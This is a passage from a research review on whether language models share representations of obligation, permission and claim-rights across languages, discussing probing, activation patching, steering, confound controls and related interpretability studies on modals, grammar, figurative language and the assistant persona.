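Dumas and colleagues also devised a test of whether concept and language are separable. Suppose the state for a word is the sum of a concept part, z(C), and a language part, z(L). Averaging the states for translations of that word in k languages gives

z(C) + (1/k) × [z(L1) + ... + z(Lk)]

If a model represents concept and language separately, averaging a word's representations across languages should preserve the concept and blend the languages. If the two were entangled, the average might not correspond to any concept, and patching it into the model should harm translation. In Llama 2, a 2023 model, patching in the average improved translation. However, the words tested were simple ones such as *book* and *lemon*, so the result may not extend to duties, which are relations that whole sentences express.

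Patching a complete hidden state also transfers the topic, the tone and everything else about the source sentence. A narrower version replaces only the component along the direction of interest. With u = d(EN) / |d(EN)|, a version of the direction with length 1, the altered state is

h′(T) = h(T) + [(h(S) − h(T))·u] u

Steering needs no source sentence. The researcher adds the English direction while the model processes Turkish:

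h′ = h + αu

The number α sets the strength. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, scale it to the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size. For the Turkish notice, the outcome could be the change in log P(yes) − log P(no) when the model answers the question about the visitor. If Δ stands for that change, a measure parallel to R is

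(Δ with the English direction − Δ with a random one) / (Δ with the Turkish direction − Δ with a random one)

Liu and colleagues add a way to find out which part of a direction does the work. They average the directions from all the other languages, scale the result to length 1 and call it the other-language mean, m. They then split the target language's own direction v into its component along m and a remainder:

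remainder = v − (v·m) m

If steering with m works in Turkish and steering with the remainder works less well, the effective part of the Turkish direction is the part it shares with other languages.

Patching and steering can support the strongest claim, that the model uses the direction in every language. A positive result shows that changing the state along that direction is enough to change the output. To test whether the direction is also necessary, researchers remove it from the state by computing h′ = h − (h·u)u, where h is the state and u is the unit vector along the direction.

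### Confounds and controls

The most obvious risk in a study of obligation is that the probe detects modal words. Language models themselves treat these words as cues: *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that adding expressions of obligation to sentences from datasets about morality always raised the proportion that models classed as deontic. A test set therefore needs duties without modals ("Payment is due on Friday") and modals without duties ("You must be tired"). Li and Kim also subtracted the average hidden state for each token from the states they read at that token, so that their probes could not succeed by recognising the token. They then ran probes on the token just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where probes should fail, and they did. A duty probe that succeeded before the modal appeared would be detecting the topic, perhaps because more of the duties concerned taxes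 and more of the permissions concerned parks.

Translated test sentences also create overlap. If the Turkish sentences are translations of the English ones, the two directions are derived from sentences that share topics, structure and any quirks of the original set. In the speech model, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotion directions disappeared when researchers stopped using the same speakers for both. Said and colleagues asked Hausa and Yoruba authors to write their own sentences without seeing the English. A study of obligation could do the same and also test the probe on topics absent from its training data. Using original sentences would also avoid a problem seen in Polish translations of European Union law, which use more modals than original texts do.

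Duties also tend to be less welcome than permissions, and *must* can sound ruder than *may*. A supposed duty direction could thus be a direction for unpleasantness or, in languages such as Korean and Japanese that mark politeness on the verb, for a speech level. One remedy is to include welcome duties ("The museum must refund your ticket") and unwelcome permissions ("The landlord may evict you"). Another is to estimate a direction s for sentiment or politeness from sentences that state no norms, and remove it from the duty direction d:

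d′ = d − [(d·s) / (s·s)] s

When Li and Kim removed directions for plausibility, truth and similar properties in this way, their grammar probes worked almost as well as before. To check the method, they also removed the average of directions from other grammar datasets, and the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The formula removes only one linear component. If being unwelcome is part of being a prohibition, removing a direction for unwelcomeness will also remove part of the concept of prohibition.

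Tests also need to account for sentence length, especially because Turkish can express a duty in one word where English needs three. In one model, Said and colleagues found a Yoruba "sentiment" direction that was almost identical from sample to sample, but it had an overlap of 0.997 with a direction that separated long sentences from short ones.

A probe may also do the work itself instead of finding it done in the hidden states. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising words, and defined

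selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe trained on representations from ELMo, a 2018 model, scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on a control task with random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its similar tagging accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. For obligation, a researcher could randomly assign "duty" or "no duty" to each main verb, such as *pay* or *leave*, and test how well a probe learns the assignment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control that shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. The equivalent for obligation would be to shuffle the labels among sentences on the same topic.

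Testing transfer between languages partly protects against memorising, since English vocabulary helps little in Turkish. Steering experiments also need controls, and stricter ones than random directions. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, compare each vector with one built in the same way for a rival concept.

Finally, the number of languages limits the conclusions that any such study can support. Seventeen languages yield 272 ordered pairs, but each language appears in 32 of them, so a single unusual language can affect many results. When Rahbar treated every pair as independent evidence, steering seemed to work less well between more distant languages (p = 0.0006). The trend was no longer significant when the analysis treated each language as the unit (p = 0.155).

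### A direct test

A direct test would use sentences that vary four things independently: force (necessity or possibility), flavour (based on a rule or on evidence), negation (absent, on the act or on the modal) and subject (either of two parties). That gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. Some languages have no single natural sentence for some combinations, and native speakers would have to confirm the reading of every sentence in context.

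The sentences in the table differ in modal force (obligation or permission) and in negation. Each should follow a phrase such as "Under the lease", so that "may not leave" isn't read as "might not leave".

| Sentence | Logical form | Necessity word? | Negation? | Any duty? | Prohibition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant must leave | O(p) | yes | no | yes | no |
| The tenant must not leave | O(not p) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
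| The tenant may leave | P(p) | no | no | no | no |
| The tenant may not leave | not P(p) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The tenant need not leave | not O(p) | yes | yes | no | no |

A probe for prohibition should group *must not* with *may not* and keep *need not* apart. A probe that detects necessity words would instead group *must not* with *need not*, and one that detects negation would group all three. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. On equal numbers of the five sentences, a negation detector would identify prohibitions with 80% accuracy, since it would be wrong only about *need not*. Researchers should therefore report accuracy for each type of sentence.

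A probe could still pass in English by memorising the word pairs *must not* and *may not*. Memorisation is harder in other languages. Iatridou and Zeijlstra give relevant examples in *On the scopal interaction of negation and deontic modals*. Spanish *no debe salir* forbids leaving, while *no tiene que salir* removes a duty to leave, although both contain a verb of necessity. For most Dutch speakers, *moet niet* forbids, but German *muss nicht*, with a closely related verb, only exempts. A probe that relied on the resemblance between the two verbs would get one of them wrong. In Russian, the reading of a negated *dolzhna* ("obliged") can depend on which word the speaker stresses, so researchers could not label such sentences by rule.

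Hausa, Thai and Kîîtharaka, a Bantu language of Kenya, would be a harder test. Mucha, Engels and colleagues report in *Negative modality in Hausa, Thai and Kı̂ı̂tharaka* that speakers of these languages generally express negative modal meanings with a modal and a separate negation, but express prohibition with a single word. An English probe that recognised these one-word prohibitions could not be relying on a combination of modal and negation. Such words may be comparatively easy to find in other languages too. Uegaki, Mucha and colleagues (2023) report in *Deontic priority in the lexicalization of impossibility modals* that if a language has a single word for any kind of impossibility, it has one for prohibition.

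To vary flavour without changing the words, a researcher can put the same sentence in two contexts. "The guard must be at the gate" states a duty after "According to the rota" and draws a conclusion after "The lights are on, so". The same works with *may*. If a probe trained to tell *must* from *may* in the rota sentences does equally well in the sentences about lights, it has learned force and not obligation. The four averages also allow a test of whether obligation is more than necessity plus a norm. Writing m for the average hidden state in each condition,

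interaction = [m(must, rule) − m(may, rule)] − [m(must, evidence) − m(may, evidence)]

If the interaction vector is no larger than those from shuffled labels, the model represents obligation as the sum of two more general parts, as Kratzer's account of modals would suggest. All languages could still share those parts.

Claim-rights need a different contrast. A sentence that gives one party a claim gives the other a duty, so no label for the whole sentence can tell the two apart. The label has to belong to a party, and swapping the parties reverses it:

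| Sentence | Has the duty | Has the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant owes the landlord €500 | tenant | landlord |
| The landlord has a claim against the tenant for €500 | tenant | landlord |
| The landlord owes the tenant €500 | landlord | tenant |
| The tenant has a claim against the landlord for €500 | landlord | tenant |

A model that represented the relation Hohfeld described would group the sentences about the tenant's debt together, whichever party they name first, and do the same with the sentences about the landlord's debt. A model that grouped by vocabulary would pair the two sentences with *owes*, and one that grouped by word order would pair the two that begin with the tenant. To test how the model represents one party's status, a researcher could add "As for the tenant" to every sentence and take the hidden state at the last word. A probe trained on that state to detect who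 has the duty should change its output when the parties swap, and a probe for the claim should give the opposite output.

If the test sentences involve only two parties, the probe for the duty-holder and the probe for the claim-holder could be a single probe with its sign reversed. Adding a neighbour who has neither a duty nor a claim would distinguish the two probes, as would a contract that gives each party both. The sentences must also distinguish the claim-holder from whoever benefits. In "The tenant owes it to the landlord to pay the plumber", the plumber gets the money but the landlord has the claim. Sentences with *right* should include bare privileges, such as a right to pick up a shell on the beach, so that a probe that only detects the word would fail.

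The materials used to test probe transfer could also be used to test steering. The researcher would add the English duty direction to the model's activations as it reads a Turkish permission, then ask whether a visitor who did not sign in broke a rule, and whether the visitor was free not to sign in. Steering toward duty should make "yes" more likely for the first question and less likely for the second, whereas a direction that merely favored "yes" would make it more likely for both. The wording of such questions matters. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models infer permission from obligation, and counted GPT-4o as wrong for rejecting the step from "You must follow the rules of the game" to "You can choose to follow the rules of the game". But "can choose to" suggests that following the rules is optional, so the item may have measured whether the model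 picks up on that suggestion.

St'át'imcets and Nez Perce would be among the most informative languages to test, because their modals need not distinguish *must* from *may*. But they have few speakers and little written text, so including them may be impossible. Even a probe trained and tested in one of these languages could easily fail, and a failed transfer from English would then not be evidence against a shared representation.

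## How far other concepts are shared across languages

Nobody appears to have run this test on duty or permission, but researchers have run parts of it on other concepts, including everyday objects, verb tense, metaphor and the character a chatbot plays. How often those concepts turn out to be shared across languages gives a rough starting estimate of how likely obligation is to be shared.

### Everyday words

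Dumas and colleagues showed that averaging a word's hidden states from several languages improves translation, but they began with a simpler experiment. They ran Llama 2 on two prompts, each with five examples of word translation followed by a new word to translate. One prompt might ask the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the last token's hidden state at a single layer from the first run into the second.

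Copying the last token's state at the first dozen layers made no difference, and the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. Copying it at the next few layers made the model write "lemon" in Italian, and copying it from about layer 16 onwards produced "book" in Italian. The output language therefore reached the last token a few layers before the concept did. When Dumas and colleagues instead copied the states of the word to be translated, the model wrote "book" in Chinese, which was not the correct answer to either prompt.

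The averaging test used this second arrangement, with source prompts in five language pairs. Averaging over several prompts in the same language pair did not improve translation, so the benefit came from combining languages and not just from averaging out noise. Five other models from 2023 and 2024 showed the same improvement. The models could also define the averaged concept about as well as when given the word itself, or slightly better.

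This is strong evidence that the models use a shared representation, at least for simple words. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts specific to one language, such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Opposites

Obligation is more like an operation on a word than like an object, because the operator O applies to any state of affairs, much as "the opposite of" applies to any adjective that has an opposite. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applied to and the language of the answer.

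The researchers then replaced one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the "opposite" features and inserted "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from English, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. A similar experiment on norms would replace the features for duty with features for permission and leave the act and the language unchanged.

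The synonym features took effect only at about four times their normal strength, so the intervention produced states that ordinary text would not. The sharing was also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues call multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the most influential in all three. English also had a special status. The features for "large" acted more directly on the English word than on its French and Chinese equivalents, which depended more on additional language-specific features.

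Lindsey and colleagues tested how general the pattern was by translating paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese and counting the features that were active in both versions. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

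Overlap also depends on context. In preliminary notes in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer features than the first. These results suggest that the model represents meaning more fully as it processes more text. If so, a study that used isolated sentences such as "The tenant must leave" could underestimate how much of the representation of duty is shared.

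### Tense, number, gender and mood

Some languages express obligation through grammar, as Turkish does with *-meli*, so grammatical categories are another useful comparison. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied 23 languages in two 2024 models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained a probe for each category in each language, then identified the 32 sparse autoencoder features with the most influence on each probe.

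Different languages shared up to half of these features for the same category. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When Brinkmann and colleagues switched off every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so a small set of features accounted for most of what the probes detected.

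The autoencoders learned their features mainly from English text, which may have made features specific to other languages harder to find. The true degree of sharing could therefore be lower than measured. But the autoencoder for Llama reconstructed hidden states reasonably well in languages such as Turkish and Japanese, though not as well as in English.

Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the strength of single features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other categories. For some categories one feature was not enough, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each language and category. They noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had less effect on what the model wrote. A feature that strongly influenced a duty probe might likewise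 have little effect on the model's answers about duties.

The steering tests did not cover mood, the grammatical category that includes the imperative and, in many grammars, the Turkish *-meli* form, and older evidence on mood is less encouraging. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) studied individual neurons (single numbers in the hidden state) in three multilingual models. They picked the 50 most informative neurons for each category and language. On average, about 20% of these overlapped between languages, but for mood only a handful of language pairs shared neurons. The proportion of such pairs was at most 7% for mood in any of the models, compared with up to 23% for tense, according to their results table, which is reprinted in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024).

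There are several reasons to be cautious about the result for mood. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, which is why Brinkmann and colleagues preferred sparse autoencoder features. Grammatical categories also differ in how many values they have, which may explain part of the difference between mood and tense. Finally, mood covers wishes, commands and hypothetical statements as well as duties, so two languages could share a representation of obligation even if they have little overlap for mood as a whole.

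### Grammatical correctness and distance between languages

A representation shared among English, Dutch and German may not extend to languages that are built very differently. The English-trained probes for grammatical correctness in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* worked best on Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model. On that model, the probe ranked a random acceptable sentence above a random unacceptable one 83% of the time in Swedish, 70% in Italian and Japanese, and 65% in Russian. Guessing would give 50%. Japanese is much further from English than Russian is, so distance does not explain these figures well, although the test sets also differed in difficulty. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English ones. A study of duty that trained its probes only on English could therefore overstate how widely representations are shared across languages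 in general.

Rahbar directly tested whether transfer of subject-verb agreement depends on the distance between languages, using seventeen languages and XGLM-1.7B, the 2021 model. The study measured typological distance, which reflects how much two languages differ in syntactic features such as word order. Transfer was worse between more distant languages (r = −0.66), and distance accounted for 43% of the variation.

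The probes for Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Urdu complicate this result because they did no better than guessing on their own languages. These are four of the five languages most distant from the rest of the sample. Without them the correlation weakens to −0.47, and Rahbar's uncertainty range for it, from −0.77 to +0.18, includes zero. But leaving them out also removes most of the long distances, which would weaken the correlation even if the probes had worked. The data cannot show how much of the decline is due to less sharing and how much to worse probes. A lack of training examples does not seem to explain the four failures, since almost every language had 180 and the Basque probe reached 75.5% accuracy with only 163.

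Steering gave different results. Rahbar added the direction from one language while the model read another, and measured the change in the ratio of the grammatical sentence's probability to that of its ungrammatical counterpart. Compared with a random direction of the same size, the other language's direction multiplied this ratio by about 17 on average, and a language's own direction multiplied it by about 500. Directions from all seventeen languages raised the ratio more than random ones on average, including those from the four languages with failed probes. The gains showed no reliable relation to distance, although a moderate relation would be easy to miss with only seventeen languages.

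If an English duty probe failed on Turkish, steering with the English direction would still be worth trying. A probe works only if the two classes of sentences are separable along its direction, whereas steering only requires that moving activations along that direction affects the output.

### Figures of speech

Metaphors and idioms depend heavily on the wording of a particular language, so they are a demanding test of whether languages share a direction for a concept. Liu and colleagues compared figurative sentences with plain image captions to find directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm. They then gave a model a plain caption, asked it to continue the text, and added a direction from a different language. They used another language model to judge whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech. A human annotator agreed with that model's judgments on 93.5% of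 800 outputs, all from steering within English or Chinese.

Across 408 comparisons in four models and six languages, steering raised the average rate of the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. The comparisons included 233 statistically significant gains and 6 significant losses. The rate rose by 17.2 percentage points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom and 5.1 for irony, but only 1.0 for sarcasm.

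In Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, Bengali directions raised the rate of figurative language in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, while directions from other languages left the rate in Bengali almost unchanged. This may be because the model had difficulty writing figurative Bengali. When the researchers asked it outright for a figure of speech in Bengali, it produced one only 20.8% of the time. Another model, Ministral, did so 61.1% of the time and also responded better to steering in Bengali.

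The average of the directions from other languages worked at least as well as the target language's own direction in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. Removing the overlap with that average from the target language's own direction made it work less well in all 24. This is good evidence that much of the direction's effect comes from a component shared across languages.

The meaning of the shared component is less clear. In English and Chinese tests, an average of directions for other figures of speech also raised the rate of the intended figure, so a "metaphor" direction may partly represent vivid writing in general. A direction for duty could have the same problem, since an English prohibition direction might make a model more likely to report duties in Turkish merely because both involve rules.

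### The assistant persona in 31 languages

The studies above cover up to 23 languages, most of them with plenty of text on the web. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) compares the assistant persona, the helpful character that a chat model adopts unless someone asks it to play another, across 31 languages. Nine of these languages each account for less than 0.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web.

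They used Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, and asked it the same 50 questions with and without instructions to play one of 30 roles, such as a doctor, a hacker or an alien. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the questions and instructions, and another model picked out the answers in which Qwen stayed fully in its role. For each language, they averaged Qwen's states over all answer tokens and computed the difference-of-means direction from the role-playing states to the assistant states.

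The main results come from the middle layer. The cosine between the English direction and those of the other 30 languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743.

Sampling error explains little of this variation. Directions from two independent runs had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. The standard correction for sampling error raises the cosine between the English and Swahili directions only from 0.378 to about 0.41. That is far above the cosine of two random directions, so the two are related, but most of the Swahili direction is orthogonal to the English one.

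Similarity to English rose with a language's share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.774).

| Share of Common Crawl pages | Languages | Examples | Mean cosine with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | Spanish, Japanese, Indonesian | 0.846 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | Korean, Arabic, Hindi | 0.777 |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | Tamil, Burmese, Swahili | 0.577 |

The direction was also longer in languages with more text (0.904), meaning the assistant and role-playing states were further apart. Qwen stayed fully in its role in 82% of answers in the best-resourced group but only 38% in the least-resourced one. This difference might have distorted the comparison, so Yoo and colleagues repeated the analysis with all the answers, and the correlations barely changed. The assistant's default state showed the same pattern without any role-playing answers.

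They also checked whether another factor could explain the apparent effect of resources. Similarity of vocabulary to English no longer predicted the cosine once they controlled for web share, but tokenization still did. Languages whose text the model splits into more pieces had directions less like the English one, even at equal web share. Web share also had an effect separate from tokenization. A shortage of text may therefore affect the direction partly through the way the model splits words.

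The average position of the hidden states also differed. Earlier work on English had set a threshold along the direction, below which a model counts as drifting away from the assistant persona. In all 30 other languages, the default assistant state fell below that threshold, so a detector using it would have raised false alarms.

Chinese did not fit the pattern. It has one of the largest shares of web text, but its cosine with English was 0.621, the lowest among the well-resourced languages. Its average cosine with the other 29 non-English languages was 0.509, compared with 0.785 between pairs of languages other than Chinese. Its direction was also the longest. These differences may be because Qwen's developer, which is Chinese, trained the model to behave differently in Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's Chinese persona may include rule-following, since Qwen3 models avoid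 politically sensitive topics in that language.

Some support for this comes from a method that estimates which words a direction makes a model more likely to produce. In 26 languages the top word was *recommendations* or *policies*, while the Chinese direction was associated with *adherence*. But a few words are weak evidence, and the training data that could settle the question are not public.

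The Chinese case also shows a weakness in using the persona as a guide to how models represent obligation. Two directions can differ because a model represents the same concept in two ways, or because it has learned two different concepts. If an assistant behaves differently in Chinese, its persona is to that extent a different concept. A study of obligation could keep the concept constant, which Yoo and colleagues could not do, because "The tenant must pay" and its Chinese translation can state the same duty.

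The link with language resources also appeared in two other models, strongly in Gemma 2 27B (0.834) and more weakly in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482). This is only a correlation, and nobody checked the translations, which may well have been worse in the languages with less text.

### Why less text may mean less sharing

A model that performs badly in a language may still have a shared representation of the concept. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models form a shared space in their middle layers whether or not English dominates their training text. It attributes poor performance in other languages partly to weak grouping in those layers, but also to problems in the early and late layers. Tokenizers that favour English make the early layers devote processing to reassembling words, and the late layers have only weak features for producing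 text in those languages.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) found a broadly similar division in Llama 3.2 1B, a 2024 model. Features specific to one of the 15 languages they studied were mostly in the middle to late layers, while features common to nine or more were mostly in the early to middle layers. They counted only features active on more than a tenth of the tokens in at least one language, which would leave out a feature that responded only to duties.

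A model could therefore have a good shared representation of obligation and still answer questions about duties badly in Bengali, because its early layers process the question poorly or its late layers produce the answer poorly. But the low cosine similarity for Swahili came from the middle layer, where sharing should be greatest, so weak early and late layers are probably not the whole explanation.

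### What this makes likely for obligation

All of these concepts were at least partly shared, even those that languages express very differently, so it would be surprising if obligation were an exception. A direct test would most likely show that English and Spanish duty directions are similar, that English probes and steering work in most well-resourced languages, and that the similarity is much lower for languages like Swahili.

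This inference is weak, partly because the concepts were not chosen at random. Researchers tend to choose concepts that are easy to label and that they expect to find, and studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. On the other hand, many of the models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. If larger models share more across languages, as Anthropic's comparison suggests, the results may understate how much current models share.

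A positive result might also not be about obligation itself, because languages might share only its more general parts, such as necessity. The figurative-language results show that a direction can work across languages without being specific to the concept it is named after.

Most of these concepts are also simpler in structure than duties and claim-rights. Past tense is a property of a verb, and Brinkmann and colleagues detected it in the sum of the hidden states of all the words in a sentence. A duty connects a person, an act and a norm, and a claim-right adds a second person. Finding an opposite comes closest to this structure, but "opposite" is a symmetrical relation. If large is the opposite of small, small is the opposite of large, whereas a tenant who owes a landlord rent is not owed rent in return. None of these experiments tested whether a model tracks such roles in the same way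 across languages, so they are a better guide to prohibition and duty than to claim-rights.

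## Modal verbs and legal clauses inside models

No published study appears to have tested whether a probe for a deontic concept, such as obligation or permission, transfers between languages. The closest studies cover either a different concept in several languages or a deontic concept in English alone. Many of them also use models from before 2025, so their results can't be assumed to hold for current systems.

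### Near misses in several languages

Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, trained linear probes to detect dozens of grammatical features at once in multilingual BERT, a 2018 model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. One of the Turkish features was the necessitative mood, which expresses obligation with the suffix *-meli*, as in *ödemelisiniz* ("you must pay"). No other language in the study had that label, so the study could not test whether the probe transferred across languages. The label also covers more than obligation, because Turkish speakers use *-meli* for inferences too ("She must be at home").

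The Afrikaans and Hebrew probes used a single label for modal verbs, covering both obligation and permission. The Afrikaans probe scored 0.96 out of 1 on the model's initial word representations, which do not yet reflect context, and 0.99 in the middle layers, so it could have succeeded largely by recognising a handful of words. The Hebrew probe's score rose from 0.44 to 0.74, so context helped more there. Shapiro and colleagues did not test either probe on the other language.

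They applied their probes to six new languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Yoruba. The probes recognised nouns well but not adjectives, so success with one grammatical category is weak evidence of success with another. The same label can also have different meanings across languages. Finnish and Turkish both have a "potential" mood in this annotation scheme, but the Finnish form means that something is probable, while the Turkish one covers ability and permission.

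Legal training in one language can improve a model's answers in another. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) describes an experiment with BERT-type models and the German road traffic code, a text full of duties and prohibitions. The models learned about the law from German text only, while a classifier on top of them learned from English questions and answers. On new English questions, five models gained between 0.094 and 0.499 on a scale from 0 to 1. Others transferred poorly, and one lost 0.148. After fine-tuning, all models scored between 0.862 and 0.878.

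The gains are evidence that the models learned something from German text that was useful in English. They may have learned what particular traffic rules require, or simply had practice with legal text, and neither needs a common representation of obligation. The similar final scores are even weaker evidence, because fine-tuning might have brought the models to that level without training on German law.

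### Rules and guesses: two senses of "may" and "must"

The most detailed evidence about modal verbs inside language models concerns English. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models distinguish the epistemic sense of *may* and *must* from the root sense, which covers ability as well as obligation and permission.

RoBERTa and GPT-2, both from 2019, and Pythia 6.9B, from 2023, were trained on large, varied collections of text. The other four models were small versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2 trained on about five million words of either speech addressed to children or Wikipedia text.

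For each verb and sense, Başar and colleagues took labelled sentences, added up the modal's hidden states at the last four layers, and averaged the results to get a prototype, p. They then compared each new sentence's state, h, with the two prototypes for its verb:

predicted sense = root if cos(h, p(root)) > cos(h, p(epistemic)), and epistemic otherwise

Guessing would be right half the time. The test sentences came from four sets. The most carefully controlled has 160 items, 40 for each combination of verb and sense, and 25 adults had confirmed the intended readings. Each item begins with a context sentence that favours one reading. EPOS, the largest set, has about 2,000 sentences from European Parliament debates and film subtitles, without context. The last two sets contain the same 328 utterances from recordings of British mothers and young children at play. One set presents each utterance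 alone, and the other includes up to five preceding utterances.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the three larger models on the first two sets.

| Model | Sentences | *May*, root | *May*, epistemic | *Must*, root | *Must*, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 160 checked items | 100 | 100 | 93 | 95 |
| GPT-2 | 160 checked items | 97 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 160 checked items | 90 | 100 | 93 | 93 |
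| RoBERTa | EPOS | 95 | 99 | 95 | 87 |
| GPT-2 | EPOS | 26 | 99 | 99 | 8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | EPOS | 27 | 99 | 98 | 19 |

All three did well on the checked items, where the small models averaged between 38% and 74% per verb. But on EPOS, GPT-2 and Pythia matched nearly every *must* to the root prototype and most uses of *may* to the epistemic one. RoBERTa did much better. It can use the words after the modal as well as those before it, and a following *have* or *be* is often a good clue ("She must have left").

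Başar and colleagues explain the lopsided results by frequency. In mostly written American English, 83% of uses of *may* are epistemic and 84% of uses of *must* are root. Without helpful context, they suggest, the larger models fall back on the commoner sense. A second measurement on the checked items supports this. The surprisal of a modal is

surprisal = −log P(modal | context)

and is lower when the model finds the word more predictable. The larger models found *may* more predictable in epistemic contexts and *must* more predictable in root contexts, while the small models had no clear preference.

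Frequency may not be the whole explanation, though. A prototype is an average, so the average epistemic state must be closer to the epistemic prototype than to the root one. If 81% of the epistemic states are closer to the root prototype, as with Pythia's *must*, a minority with unusually large values must be pulling the average away from the rest. These may be modals at the start of a sentence. Film subtitles contain lines such as "Must be the wind", and in models like GPT-2 the first token of a text often has a hidden state of exceptionally large magnitude. If these modals are the cause, Pythia's 19% partly reflects how the prototypes were computed.

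The small models' results give some reason to take this seriously. On the same EPOS sentences, these models identified between 74% and 84% of the epistemic uses of *must*, and it would be odd if a model trained on five million words represented the distinction so much better than Pythia. Wrong labels are too rare to explain the difference. An automatic procedure assigned the labels, and a later study of German modals reports that a manual check of 420 sentences found 92% of the labels correct.

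In the recordings of mothers and children, adding the preceding utterances raised GPT-2's accuracy on epistemic *must* from 26% to 75%, and Pythia's from 58% to 77%. The models may be using context to choose a sense, but the improvement could also arise because a modal with text in front of it is never the first token.

Even on the checked items, scores may be high only because the prototypes capture a difference in topic, with one set of contexts about rules and the other about evidence. Li and Kim's control, which tests the token before the critical one, would help rule this out.

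The comparison is also between root and epistemic flavours, rather than between obligation and permission. Each verb had its own pair of prototypes, and nobody compared the root prototype of *must* with that of *may*. As a first step, the same data could be used to test whether the difference between the root and epistemic prototypes points the same way for both verbs. If it did, the models would have a direction for flavour that is independent of force, as we would expect from Kratzer's analysis. The test would not show whether the same direction applies to Turkish or Chinese modals.

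### What a trained classifier can show

Wagner and Zarrieß (2023) had earlier studied the same distinction by training classifiers, called probes, on BERT's representations of modal verbs and of whole sentences in several varieties of English. They also tested how well BERT predicted a missing modal. Başar and colleagues, who summarise this work, preferred prototypes because a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects, though prototypes have the same limitation.

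Marasović and Frank (2016), in *Multilingual Modal Sense Classification using a Convolutional Neural Network*, trained small neural networks to sort English and German modal verbs into epistemic, deontic and dynamic (ability) senses. The deontic class contained both obligations and permissions. They trained a separate classifier for each verb in each language, so they tested only whether the same method works in both languages, not whether the same representation does.

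They obtained the German labels from English. They searched a collection of translated texts for German modals that corresponded to an unambiguous English expression, and gave the German sentence the sense of that expression. Others had labelled the English EPOS sentences in the opposite direction, using German verbs such as *erlauben* ("permit"). The procedure assumes that translators preserve the sense and that both languages divide up the senses in the same way. The second assumption is reasonable for English and German, but not for languages whose modals each have only one sense.

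The German results varied by verb. The best classifier for *dürfen* ("may") was right 99.5% of the time, but this verb is easy because its epistemic use nearly always takes the form *dürfte*. For *sollen* ("should"), the best result was 74.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. For *müssen* ("must"), it was 85.1%, but about three quarters of the test sentences were deontic, so always answering "deontic" would have scored about 75%.

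Marasović and Frank also varied the classifier's initial word representations. For *müssen*, the best classifier started with random vectors and adjusted them during training. Its only German data were the labelled sentences, yet it outperformed classifiers that started with vectors learned from large amounts of text. This shows that German sentences contain enough clues to distinguish a duty from an inference, but not that a language model trained without such labels draws the distinction, or draws it in the same way for German and English.

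### Obligations and permissions in rules

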